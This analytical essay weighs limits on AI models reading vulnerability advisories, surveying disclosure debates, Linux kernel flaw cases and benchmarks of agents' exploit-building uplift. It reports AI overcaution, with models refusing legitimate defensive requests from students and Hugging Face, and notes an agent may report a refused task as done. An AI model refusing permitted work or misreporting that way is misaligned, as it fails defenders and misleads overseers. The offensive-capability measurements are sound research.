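In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after researchers at Amazon reported a problem. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 40 security specialists, led by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, asked the government to reverse the decision. Their letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, argues that the research behind the controls concerned a model's ability to tell whether code is insecure, which any model needs to write secure code. This argument is relevant to training data. Several signatories run companies that sell security products.

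If that is right, a model that has never learned about past flaws may repeat them. Schneier similarly argued in 2001 that human programmers could not learn from one another's mistakes without publication.

The signatories cite no experiment, and they were writing about judging code, whereas a CVE description usually contains no code. A model could learn what improper input validation looks like from textbooks, secure-coding guides and the before-and-after versions of repaired programs. Filtering out only the advisories might therefore do little damage to its coding, though filtering out the repairs as well could do a lot. A developer could test this by training two models that differed only in this material and counting the flaws in the code each wrote.

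A model can learn which package versions are unsafe from advisories, but not from general security principles. A coding model may write faultless code and still leave a new project open to attack by adding an unsafe version such as Ferrywren 4.2.0. Pretraining is a poor way to teach this because the list of unsafe versions changes every day, so the model needs to check the package when it writes the code. This is therefore a stronger argument against banning models from reading advisories than against leaving advisories out of pretraining.

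It can be hard to block requests for exploits without also blocking secure coding. Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's published list of what they should and should not stop classes secure coding, fixing known flaws, managing patches and asking about historical vulnerabilities as benign. But when Anthropic released Fable, the security researcher Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that even asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, SC Media reported.

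### Text that stays public

No developer can withdraw the Ferrywren advisory from the web. Anthropic considers whether information is already public in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated as serious, but it would rate zero today because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

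An attacker with an agent may not need the advisory. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, a May 2026 post by the blogger jefftk, describes a Linux developer who fixed a serious flaw in public but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its significance and made it public, which ended the embargo. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later case in which a developer found that agents could discover an exploit from little more than a rough idea of the problem, well before the public patch. If a rumour or a code change is enough, barring a model from reading advisories withholds little that an attacker needs.

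The reply is that attackers still have work to do after reading an advisory. Anthropic's zero applies to finding Log4Shell. Someone who wants to break into a system running an old version of Ferrywren still needs an exploit, and if nobody has published one, a model that writes it saves them real effort. Anthropic accepts the security community's view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, but it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches. This comes close to a rule about advisories, although it restricts generating exploits rather than using the advisory text. The fact that advisories are public is a strong argument against rules on reading them but a weak one against rules on writing exploits.

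### Refusals and honest users

The remaining argument is that refusals mostly stop people without bad intentions. An attacker expects a refusal and prepares for it, while a hospital technician who is refused may go back to doing the job by hand.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of refusal happens. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, collected 2,390 prompts from a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities (the task closest to working with an advisory) and no requests to analyse logs.

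Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Students who explained that they were authorised were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused prompts without the explanation, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

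The figures need some caution. The researchers detected refusals by matching patterns in the text, and they counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Judging from the percentages, only about one prompt in twenty contained an offensive term, so that comparison depends on a small group. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the study cannot show how many students would have got their answer by rephrasing the request. Anyone who thinks of rewording a refused request can do it easily, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous defensive agent may not think of it, and could report a task as finished when the model had refused part of it.

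In July 2026, autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had driven the attack, and that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work when Hugging Face tried to use them in response. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the safeguards blocked. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would normally take.

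Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, says the switch delayed the response and that most organisations could not have switched. Running a capable model in-house requires specialists and hardware that can take months to obtain. Cisco sells security products, and Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models. Hugging Face nonetheless said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have their own model ready before an incident.

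Supporters of restriction can fairly say that developers have drawn the line badly, and that a better rule would let the students and Hugging Face through. Moussouris doubts that such a rule exists. She said that no fix for the problem that led to the export controls would leave the model as useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic openly accepts blocking many harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

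Developers could also make exceptions for emergencies. In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed a letter asking frontier developers to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Such an exception would have helped Hugging Face, but it would not help a hospital that wants to test the Ferrywren patch before an attack.

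## The case for changing what advisories say and when

Some security specialists would leave the models alone and change what advisories say or when they come out. An attacker can take the Ferrywren advisory to whichever model is least strict, but a change to the advisory itself would affect every model. Some of these specialists want publishers to say less about each flaw, while others think secrecy no longer works and want projects to publish sooner.

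Much of the argument took place in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list where people who maintain and distribute open-source software discuss flaws.

### Publishing the fix without the analysis

On 11 May, Tim Shephard (2026) suggested in *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery* that publishers state the impact of a flaw and how to fix it, and consider keeping deeper analysis in restricted channels. Shephard, who works at the firm ROI AI, had been using language models to search advisories, bug records, code reviews and commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each code change. Detailed reasoning about one flaw turned out to help find variants, meaning the same mistake in other places.

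Suppose that, while repairing Ferrywren, a maintainer writes in the public bug record that two other parts of the library read files in a similar way and probably deserve a check. Anyone who gives that comment to an agent has told it where to look. Installing version 4.2.1 doesn't protect against whatever the agent finds there, because it would be a zero-day. In 2001, Culp wanted to hide how a known flaw worked from people who would attack unpatched systems, but Shephard's worry still applies after everyone has patched.

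This proposal would barely change advisories themselves. CVE records are already short, and most of what Shephard wants to move is in bug records and code reviews, which many open-source projects keep public so that volunteers can help. Moving it would shut out some of those volunteers, along with maintainers of similar software who could have checked their own code for the same mistake. Shephard gave no figures for how much the analysis had helped the models, and no one replied to the message in its own thread.

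### Drafting an advisory with a hosted model

Two weeks earlier, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, had asked whether embargoes could still work now that people use language models. Stanley (2026) explained in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers were using hosted models to write fixes and advisories for flaws that were still secret. If the companies running those models trained on the conversations, a later user might be able to extract the secret from the model. Stanley was also tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a model, which would make an embargo pointless.

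The first worry looks weak for now. Greg Dahlman (2026), replying in the thread, pointed out that the mailing lists for coordinating open-source fixes allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model. Stanley later reported colleagues' estimate that new data takes about six months to reach public models. Stanley's projects limit embargoes to 90 days, so an advisory would normally be public before a model could learn from its draft. Stanley did not trust the six-month delay to last, however.

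A draft advisory can also leak even if no model is trained on it. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should treat any use of a cloud model as a breach of the embargo, because a service holding many secret drafts would be an excellent target for attackers. Bachmeyer did not object to models that maintainers run on their own machines. Dahlman thought coding tools were probably riskier than training, and cited one whose agent could read files without asking the user.

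A developer could promise not to train on the draft advisories that maintainers submit and to delete them quickly, which would barely hinder defenders. Stanley's colleagues noted that some business licences already promise that a model will not learn from customers' prompts. Volunteers on ordinary accounts may not have those terms, and Dahlman said that most providers enrol such users in data collection unless they opt out.

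The second worry has more evidence behind it. Clemens Lang told the list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within the embargo period. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) said that the kernel team was seeing such duplicates within the few days needed to merge a fix. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher at Cloudflare, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let people complete purchases at an online shop without paying, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand asked how many others had found it and kept quiet.

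Not everyone accepted that duplicates were common. Someone signing as ROI AI replied that they had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer suspected the message was AI-written marketing and answered it for the benefit of other readers. Dahlman objected more carefully, arguing that the cost of the search matters. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is probably within anyone's reach, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find may stay secret for longer. Duplicate reports also come from the flaws that are easiest to find with current tools, so they are weak evidence of how often people rediscover harder ones.

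Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, already merges and releases fixes without waiting, after removing unneeded detail from the commit messages. Tarreau reasons that users are exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw for as long as maintainers hold back the fix. Alan Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to signs that other Linux kernel maintainers and the developers of several widely used DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses, were starting to agree. Stanley argued that handling a flood of reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes, and that public reports would let more people help. But Dahlman warned that dropping embargoes would not produce fixes any faster and would interrupt maintainers with more emergencies.

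Stanley ended up close to where the thread began, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary and to be careful with shared models during one.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, soon showed how quiet fixes and embargoes can go wrong. Each let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer.

The security firm Theori reported the first, Copy Fail, on 23 March 2026, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). A Theori researcher had the initial idea, and the firm's AI tool searched that part of the kernel in about an hour. The fix went into the main version of the kernel on 1 April. On 29 April Theori announced the flaw and published a short script that exploited it on all the major Linux systems the firm had tested. By 1 May, CISA had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers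 are known to be using.

The fix had therefore been public for four weeks, but many distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, had not treated it as urgent. Solar Designer (2026), who helps run the private linux-distros mailing list where distributions prepare for coming disclosures, explained that Copy Fail's severity score did not make it stand out. The kernel team published scores for 168 flaws on 25 April, including Copy Fail, which got 7.8 out of 10. The others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

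The text of the notice did not help either. The CVE description repeated the programmer's explanation of the code change, and Emily Shepherd (2026) complained that it "tells a user nothing" about the threat, when it arises or what damage it does. But people in the project knew more. Brian Pak of Theori's Xint team said, in a statement quoted by Gentoo developer Sam James (2026), that his team had given the kernel's security team a fully working exploit with its report. Pak added that they had since learned that such details do not automatically reach the distributions, and that kernel commit messages are usually kept minimal.

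Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn distributions about a week before a serious flaw became public. Greg KH refused, saying that the governments and lawyers involved let the team operate only if it gave nobody early notice. He also said that the team that assigns CVE identifiers had not known an exploit was imminent, and repeated the kernel developers' long-standing advice to install every new release. Researchers can warn the distributions directly, but some have stopped doing so. The security firm Qualys had said in March that the policies of the kernel team and the linux-distros mailing list were so different that it would deal only with the kernel team, even though the distributions had reviewed and tested its patches thoroughly.

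Copy Fail is the best evidence against terse notices. Its description revealed little, as Culp would have wanted, but the distributions that needed to act could not tell that it mattered. It does not quite test Shephard's proposal, because Shephard wanted notices to state the impact clearly and this one did not.

The second flaw, Dirty Frag, was really a pair of flaws, which Hyunwoo Kim reported to the kernel developers on 29 and 30 April. Kim also sent patches for them to a public mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. The fix for one of the pair entered a public code repository on 5 May. On 7 May Kim gave the details and the exploit to linux-distros under an embargo due to last until 12 May.

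The embargo failed the same day, when someone published an exploit for the flaw that already had a public fix. Kim then released everything, with the distributions' agreement. The Decoder reported that no distribution had a patch ready, and Help Net Security reported that the other flaw had no fix. Less than two weeks had passed since Theori announced Copy Fail (Yee Ching Tok, 2026, *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*).

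News reports described a broken embargo or a parallel discovery. The person who published the exploit, under the name SiCk, gave the list a different account. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) says that another researcher, Brad Spengler, had remarked publicly that the new commit resembled Copy Fail. SiCk reports reading the commit, working out what it fixed and building an exploit, without any contact with the people under embargo or knowledge of the planned date. SiCk told Open Source For You that "anyone can read code commits."

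If that account is right, nobody leaked anything. Kim's embargo covered the explanation of a flaw whose fix was already public, and it lasted less than a day. SiCk did not mention a language model in the message to the list, so the case is evidence of what a skilled person can learn from a patch within two days. To James, it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

### What a patch gives away

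SiCk's exploit illustrates the main objection to shorter advisories, which is that anyone who compares an open-source program's repaired code with the old code can see roughly what was wrong. If Ferrywren 4.2.1 adds a check on the length of a field in calendar files, a careful reader of the code will learn that earlier versions lacked the check, whatever the maintainers write in the advisory.

Language models make this comparison faster and reduce the effort it takes. Anand used one to turn a security patch for React, a widely used tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which Anand says used to take skilled people days or weeks. The exploit only disabled a test application on Anand's own machine, which is easier than taking control of a system. Anand is also an experienced researcher and chose the example.

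A case involving nginx, a popular web server, comes closer to separating the effect of the patch from that of the advisory. On 24 March 2026, F5 released a fix and an advisory for a flaw that the security firm Calif had found with Claude's help. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), an AI tool that watches public code changes examined the fix the same day and produced a proof of concept that crashed the server. Calif says the tool did this on its own, before any advisory text named the affected part of nginx. The tool's developer runs it openly as a demonstration, and described it in *Discovering Negative-Days with LLM Workflows* as a way to spot fixes that projects have not yet announced.

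Other people have built such tools for less open purposes. In November 2026 Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them, as Liz Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. We can't infer from the framework's purpose how often it succeeds. Still, a tool that starts from the patch would work almost as well if publishers cut every advisory to a single line.

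Even an unfinished patch may be enough for someone to find an exploit. The developer mentioned earlier, whose agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the problem, is Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Simon Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*, quotes another part of Madhavapeddy's account. Someone had shared a fix for discussion, a stage that normally takes a few days, and within about ten minutes Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. Automated scanners send similar probes all the time, so the timing doesn't prove that someone was watching the repository. Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is stronger evidence, though it involved only one flaw and he knew the software well.

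The objection is strongest for open-source software. When a company does not publish its source code, specialists can still compare the old and new versions of the finished program, but this takes more work, so a vague advisory may hide more.

Quiet wording can also delay attackers by making a security fix harder to spot among the many changes a large project makes each day. Tarreau's trimmed commit messages rely on this. But one public remark like Spengler's can end the protection, and a model that checks every change can find the fix without one. Yves-Alexis Perez, in an exchange with Greg KH, told Tarreau that people who package software for others also miss security fixes when the messages do not identify them.

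European law may soon make it harder to fix security problems without disclosing them. From December 2027, according to Greg KH, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many open-source projects to report the security problems they have fixed. Manufacturers have had reporting duties since September 2026. He expects the reports to help packagers find the fixes they now miss.

### Releasing details in stages

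Several companies already delay disclosures without withholding them permanently. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in its own and other companies' software, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes its report 30 days after the fix comes out, which gives people time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). Otherwise, it publishes the report at the deadline.

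In July 2025 the team added an earlier stage, announcing within about a week of reporting a flaw which vendor and product were affected, when it had sent the report and when the deadline would expire. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Madhavapeddy's experience raises a further worry that the announcement itself is a rumour. The name of a large product gives very little indication of where to look, but the name of a small library like Ferrywren might be a useful hint.

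Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security vendors information about flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can prepare detection rules. In August 2025, after attacks on SharePoint servers led to suspicions of a leak, Microsoft said it had stopped giving some Chinese companies proof-of-concept code and would send them written descriptions instead. The program is a form of trusted access to text and code, and one dishonest member can defeat it, as with trusted access to a model.

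Browser makers hold back the bug report. Google may keep the details of a Chrome flaw private until most users have the fix, and for longer if the flaw is in a library that other projects have not yet fixed. This suits a browser because it updates itself and its maker can see how many people have the new version. The maintainers of the Ferrywren library can't see how many people have updated. The library is built into other companies' programs, each with its own schedule, and some owners will take years to update. Withholding the details until most of them had updated would keep those details from defenders for just as long.

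Staging works best if the patch stays private until release, as the Dirty Frag case shows. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists private development among Madhavapeddy's proposals, along with continuous release of fixes and virtual patching, which blocks attacks on the network before they reach the flawed program. InfoQ's report on Madhavapeddy's argument, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), also emphasises faster patching and release. Anand wants vendors to start work on a critical flaw as soon as a report arrives.

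Rushing out a fix also has risks. A few days after the Dirty Frag fix went in, Kim found that it had introduced a new kernel vulnerability, which stayed open for about nine days, according to an analysis that Solar Designer passed on to the list. Longer private testing might have caught the mistake, and Qualys valued linux-distros for that kind of review.

### Who pays for each remedy

A Ferrywren notice that gave only the versions, the impact and the fix would hinder the hospital about as much as limiting its model to the labelled fields. The team could still upgrade, but it would be harder to write detection rules and test the patch. Every reader would have the same difficulty, including teams that have never used a language model. A publisher cannot give a fuller text only to honest readers without vetting them as Microsoft does, and few open-source projects have the staff for that.

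A developer can at least try to make such distinctions by verifying users, but its rules cover only its own models. If nobody publishes a detail, no model will have it in its context, not even an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer. However, the patch reveals so much of the withheld text that withholding it is not a powerful measure.

Restricting models would also take help away from maintainers trying to speed up their fixes. Jeff, a participant in another discussion of Stanley's question, quoted Anthropic's list of defensive tasks for models, which includes writing reproduction steps for vulnerability reports, drafting patches and reviewing code changes for security bugs. Writing reproduction steps can come very close to writing an exploit. Jeff added that a project relying on AI for such work needs a comprehensive set of tests. Madhavapeddy, who was using Claude and an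 open-weight DeepSeek model, complained that small open-source projects lacked access to the most capable models and publicly asked for that access.

Faster publication shifts the burden to the people who install updates. If Ferrywren's maintainers released a fix within an hour of every report, the hospital would have more updates to install, some of them hurried, but could still install them only on Sunday nights. Its systems would be open to attack from each release until the update was installed, so it would need some temporary protection, such as turning off calendar import. It can choose the right protection only if it knows how the attack reaches the program, which a shorter advisory might omit.

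A model could give the hospital some of that detail by comparing the two versions of Ferrywren and explaining the difference, just as it would for an attacker. Shorter advisories would therefore make defenders depend more on models that can analyse patches. If developers also stopped their models from doing that analysis, the hospital would lose both the publisher's explanation and the easiest way to reconstruct it.

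## How much advisory text adds to an agent's ability to attack

A rule against using the Ferrywren advisory protects the hospital only if the advisory gives attackers something they could not easily get from the patch or find for themselves. The extra ability an attacker gains from an aid like this is usually called uplift. Researchers measure the uplift from advisory text by having the same agent attack the same flaws with and without the text and comparing how often it succeeds.

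How much advisory text helps an agent attack depends on what else the agent has. It may have only a live website to probe, or it may also have the program's source code or the patch. Once a patch is public, a developer needs to know how much the advisory adds to the patch, which is probably less than it adds to a live website alone. The same result can also look large or small depending on how it is stated. For example, a rise from 2% to 6% triples an attacker's success rate, but 94% of attempts still fail.

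### The 2024 experiment

Most discussion of the question starts from the 87% and 7% success rates that Fang and colleagues reported in April 2024. They collected 15 flaws in software that they could run themselves. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue, though two of these share a CVE number. The other was a database attack described in 2017, which they included because hackers had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The flaws affected websites, Python packages and software for running isolated programs, and eight of the 15 had high or critical severity scores.

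The agent had up to five attempts at each flaw, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had succeeded. With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%), and 40% of its individual attempts worked. Without them, it exploited one. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions, and two open-source vulnerability scanners found nothing.

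GPT-4 failed on one flaw because it could not navigate the website's menus. The detailed description of the other flaw it failed on was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions. Neither failure had much to do with security skill. Both flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the agent succeeded on nine of the 11 flaws published after that date.

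The researchers compared the agent's cost of $8.80 per exploit with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time, but half an hour now looks too short. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) needed five to 24 hours to set up and exploit each flaw in *CVE-Bench*, a later and harder collection. At the same $50 an hour, that would cost $250 to $1,200 per flaw.

### What the text supplied

Fang and colleagues also found that GPT-4, when given no description, identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. With the description, it exploited 13 of the 15. If the description only pointed to the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited the flaws it found by itself about as often. The description therefore seems to supply more than the location, perhaps the conditions that trigger the flaw or what an attacker can gain from it.

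However, this is weak evidence. The researchers counted a flaw as identified if the agent found it in any of five attempts. If the agent found a flaw in only one attempt, it had one chance to exploit it, and even with the advisory text only 40% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, five flaws would yield two successes on average, and one or none about a third of the time.

The paper also reports that the agent identified 55.6% of the newer flaws, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does, so the researchers may have counted only the nine newer flaws that the agent exploited when it had the advisory text.

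The agent's behaviour suggests that, without a description, it lacked a way to tell which kind of attack to try. It would list several possible kinds, choose one and keep trying variations of it without going back to the others. It was not giving up early, since it took about as many actions without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3). Fang and colleagues suggested that better planning, or helper agents assigned to different attacks, might improve its results without a description. If so, part of the uplift they measured came from a weakness in their agent that later builders could fix.

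### How far 15 flaws can carry the claim

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 13 successes and one. The standard 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 15 runs from about 60% to 98%, and for one out of 15 from almost zero to 32%. But those intervals apply only to flaws like the ones tested, which were not a random sample. The researchers picked only flaws they could reproduce, which favours flaws with useful descriptions and would exaggerate how much a typical CVE record helps an agent.

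Zhu and colleagues criticised the early sets for having few flaws and testing only one kind of attack on each. They were partly criticising their own work, since three of the four researchers behind the 2024 experiment also worked on CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench includes only flaws rated critical, and the best agents did much worse on it, as described below. The 87% success rate in the 2024 experiment was therefore probably due in part to easy targets, although the agents and their instructions also differed.

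Another objection is that the agent could search the web, so when given a CVE description, it might have found a published exploit and copied it. Fang and colleagues note that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, but they do not report how often the agent found an exploit online. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had the skill to write these exploits. It weakens the claim about uplift less, because a real attacker's agent can also search the web and can use the description to decide what to search for.

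An agent that has web access and knows which program it is attacking can look up the program's known flaws, even if its instructions leave out the advisory's description. GPT-4 evidently gained little from this in 2024, but a current agent might begin by looking for the advisory. Researchers would then learn little about the value of the text by removing it from the instructions, unless they also cut off web access.

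Later work repeats the 87% figure without most of these qualifications. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) doesn't mention that the figure comes from only 15 flaws, and it wrongly describes the open-source scanners that failed as commercial products.

### Websites with and without a description

CVE-Bench is a set of 40 web application flaws, all from CVE records published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. Zhu and colleagues ran three kinds of agent on GPT-4o, with five attempts at each flaw. In some runs the agent received the NVD's description of the flaw, and in others only the general task.

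CVE-Bench suggests that agents usually did better with the advisory description, but its results are too inconsistent to support a precise figure for the uplift. According to the results section, the best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description. The results section also reports that AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, had the highest success rate and did better without the description than with it, which is hard to reconcile with a best score that nearly doubles when the description is provided.

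AutoGPT's result makes sense given the scoring, because an agent free to attack any part of a site sometimes found an easier way in than the flaw in the CVE record. In one case, an agent given the description of a flaw in a payroll program got in through a different flaw in the login form. An attacker who wants to get into a particular hospital doesn't care which flaw works, so the advisory text may help them less than a test limited to the named flaw would suggest.

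The experiment also included a team of agents, which the 2024 researchers had expected to help. Supervisor agents plan the attack and send tasks to specialists, each handling one kind of flaw. A follow-up paper from the same group in 2024 had already used such teams on flaws without giving them a description. On CVE-Bench, teams reached 13% with the description, compared with 2.5% for a single agent designed for security puzzles, according to the introduction.

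The researchers had also given the team's database specialists a standard tool that tests for one common kind of database flaw. Break-ins that read a protected database table made up 68% of the team's successes without the description and 30% with it. For that kind of flaw, the tool seems to have partly substituted for the description.

Scores have risen steeply since. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0* lists 90% on the first attempt for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but doesn't specify whether the model had the descriptions. By then the flaws were well over a year old, and a new model's training data may have included information about them. *AXE* (2026) raises this problem about PenForge, another attack system, which used a model trained after its test flaws became public. When a model has learned the advisories in training, leaving them out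 of its instructions no longer shows what it could do without them, so the test understates the uplift.

### Source code, then a description, then the patch

The most useful measurement comes from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4.1 the source code of programs with known flaws and added more information in each successive condition. An attempt succeeded if it crashed the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

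| What the agent received | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Source code only | 3.5% |
| Source code and a description | 9.4% |
| The same, plus a record of the crash showing where in the code it happened | 13.1% |
| The same, plus the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The description multiplied the success rate by 2.7 and added about six percentage points, compared with a thirteenfold increase and 80 points in the 2024 experiment. The crash record added almost four more points, which is better evidence than the five flaws from 2024 that a description and an exact location help in different ways. The patch added another four points. Each addition helped here, whereas Chen and colleagues found that gains flatten as a model receives more context.

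These descriptions differ somewhat from advisories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the programmer's note on each fix, and they dropped flaws whose notes were uninformative. The median description was only 24 words, but descriptions usually gave the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Many real CVE records are vaguer. CyberGym also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and causing a crash falls short of carrying out an attack.

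Wang and colleagues checked whether the models had remembered the flaws from training. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of those disclosed before its training data ended and 5.6% of those disclosed afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. But the description added only three successes among the 142 newer flaws, which the model could not have read about: the agent succeeded eight times with it and five times without it. Descriptions may work partly by reminding a model of things it has already read, but the numbers are too small to tell.

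The same project showed that agents could find flaws nobody had told them about. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 software projects, without any descriptions of flaws, and confirmed 25 zero-days. They found another nine by accident, when agents trying to reproduce old flaws triggered different ones that were still in the current versions.

The best result in the original study was 22%, from GPT-5. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1% with the description, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The company argues that scores this high no longer separate good systems from better ones, partly because some of the remaining failures come from mismatches in the test itself. It adds that companies mostly publish results from the condition with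 the description. We can't tell from those results alone how much the description contributed to a 90% score.

### Rebuilding exploits from CVE records

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system built to produce test material for security research. Starting from a CVE record, it tries to automatically collect the source code, advisory and patch, install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a program to check that the exploit works. Several agents using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models divide the work, and separate "critic" agents review the results.

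The researchers ran it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after both models' training data ended. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The rate was 73% for code libraries like Ferrywren but 18% for desktop programs. An earlier team of human experts spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws.

The researchers took 15 CVEs that the system had reproduced every time with full information and removed parts of the record from each. The system still reproduced 11 without the advisory or any published proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the short CVE description. These figures probably exaggerate the value of the missing parts, because the system started with a perfect score and any change could only lower it. The researchers did not test the system without the description, so the experiment measures only what advisories and patches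 add to it.

The advisory helped least with the steps where attackers would most want help. When the researchers removed it, agents failed mostly at installing the program and checking the result, because advisories often mention the versions and settings involved. An attacker targeting a system that is already running can skip some of that work.

A published proof of concept helped CVE-GENIE reproduce some types of flaw but not others. It reproduced 75% of flaws that expose private information when the advisory included a proof of concept, and 22% when it didn't. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other people's browsers, the rate was 46% either way. Of all the CVEs it reproduced, 54% had no proof of concept.

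How the agents worked together mattered more than the advisory text. When agents could not revise their work after feedback, reproductions fell from 15 to five. A single agent with the same tools and all the information reproduced none. A developer that restricted advisories but ignored this kind of engineering would be limiting the smaller factor, at least for the models of 2025.

### Starting from the patch

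Tests from 2026 often give the agent information about a flaw and measure what it can do next. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gives the agent the vulnerable program and the patch for each flaw, then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking over the whole V8 process (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). *ExploitGym*, a successor to CyberGym, gives the agent a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent must turn these into an attack that runs unauthorised code.

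*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports two further tests by Anthropic. For flaws in the Firefox browser, the agent received the patch, the name of the affected component and a severity rating, but no advisory text. For flaws in the Windows kernel, it received Microsoft's advisory, the old and new versions of the compiled program and an analysis of the differences, but no source code.

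Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected security partners, had the best result in each case. Anthropic's researchers turned off the safeguards on the public models they tested alongside it.

| Test | Advisory or description? | Patch? | Flaws Mythos Preview triggered | Flaws it fully exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (V8) | No | Yes | Nearly all models could trigger the flaws | 21 of 41 |
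| *ExploitGym* | Yes | No | Supplied to the agent | 157 of 898 |
| Firefox | No | Yes | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows | Yes | Yes, without source code | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The Firefox result shows that a strong model can build exploits from a patch without the advisory. Models also improved quickly, from Claude Opus 4.5, which could trigger two of the 18 Firefox flaws, to Opus 4.8, which could trigger 11. It is unclear how much the advisory contributed to the Windows result, because the researchers did not repeat that test without it. Comparing it with the Firefox result does not help, since the programs, flaws and type of attack were different.

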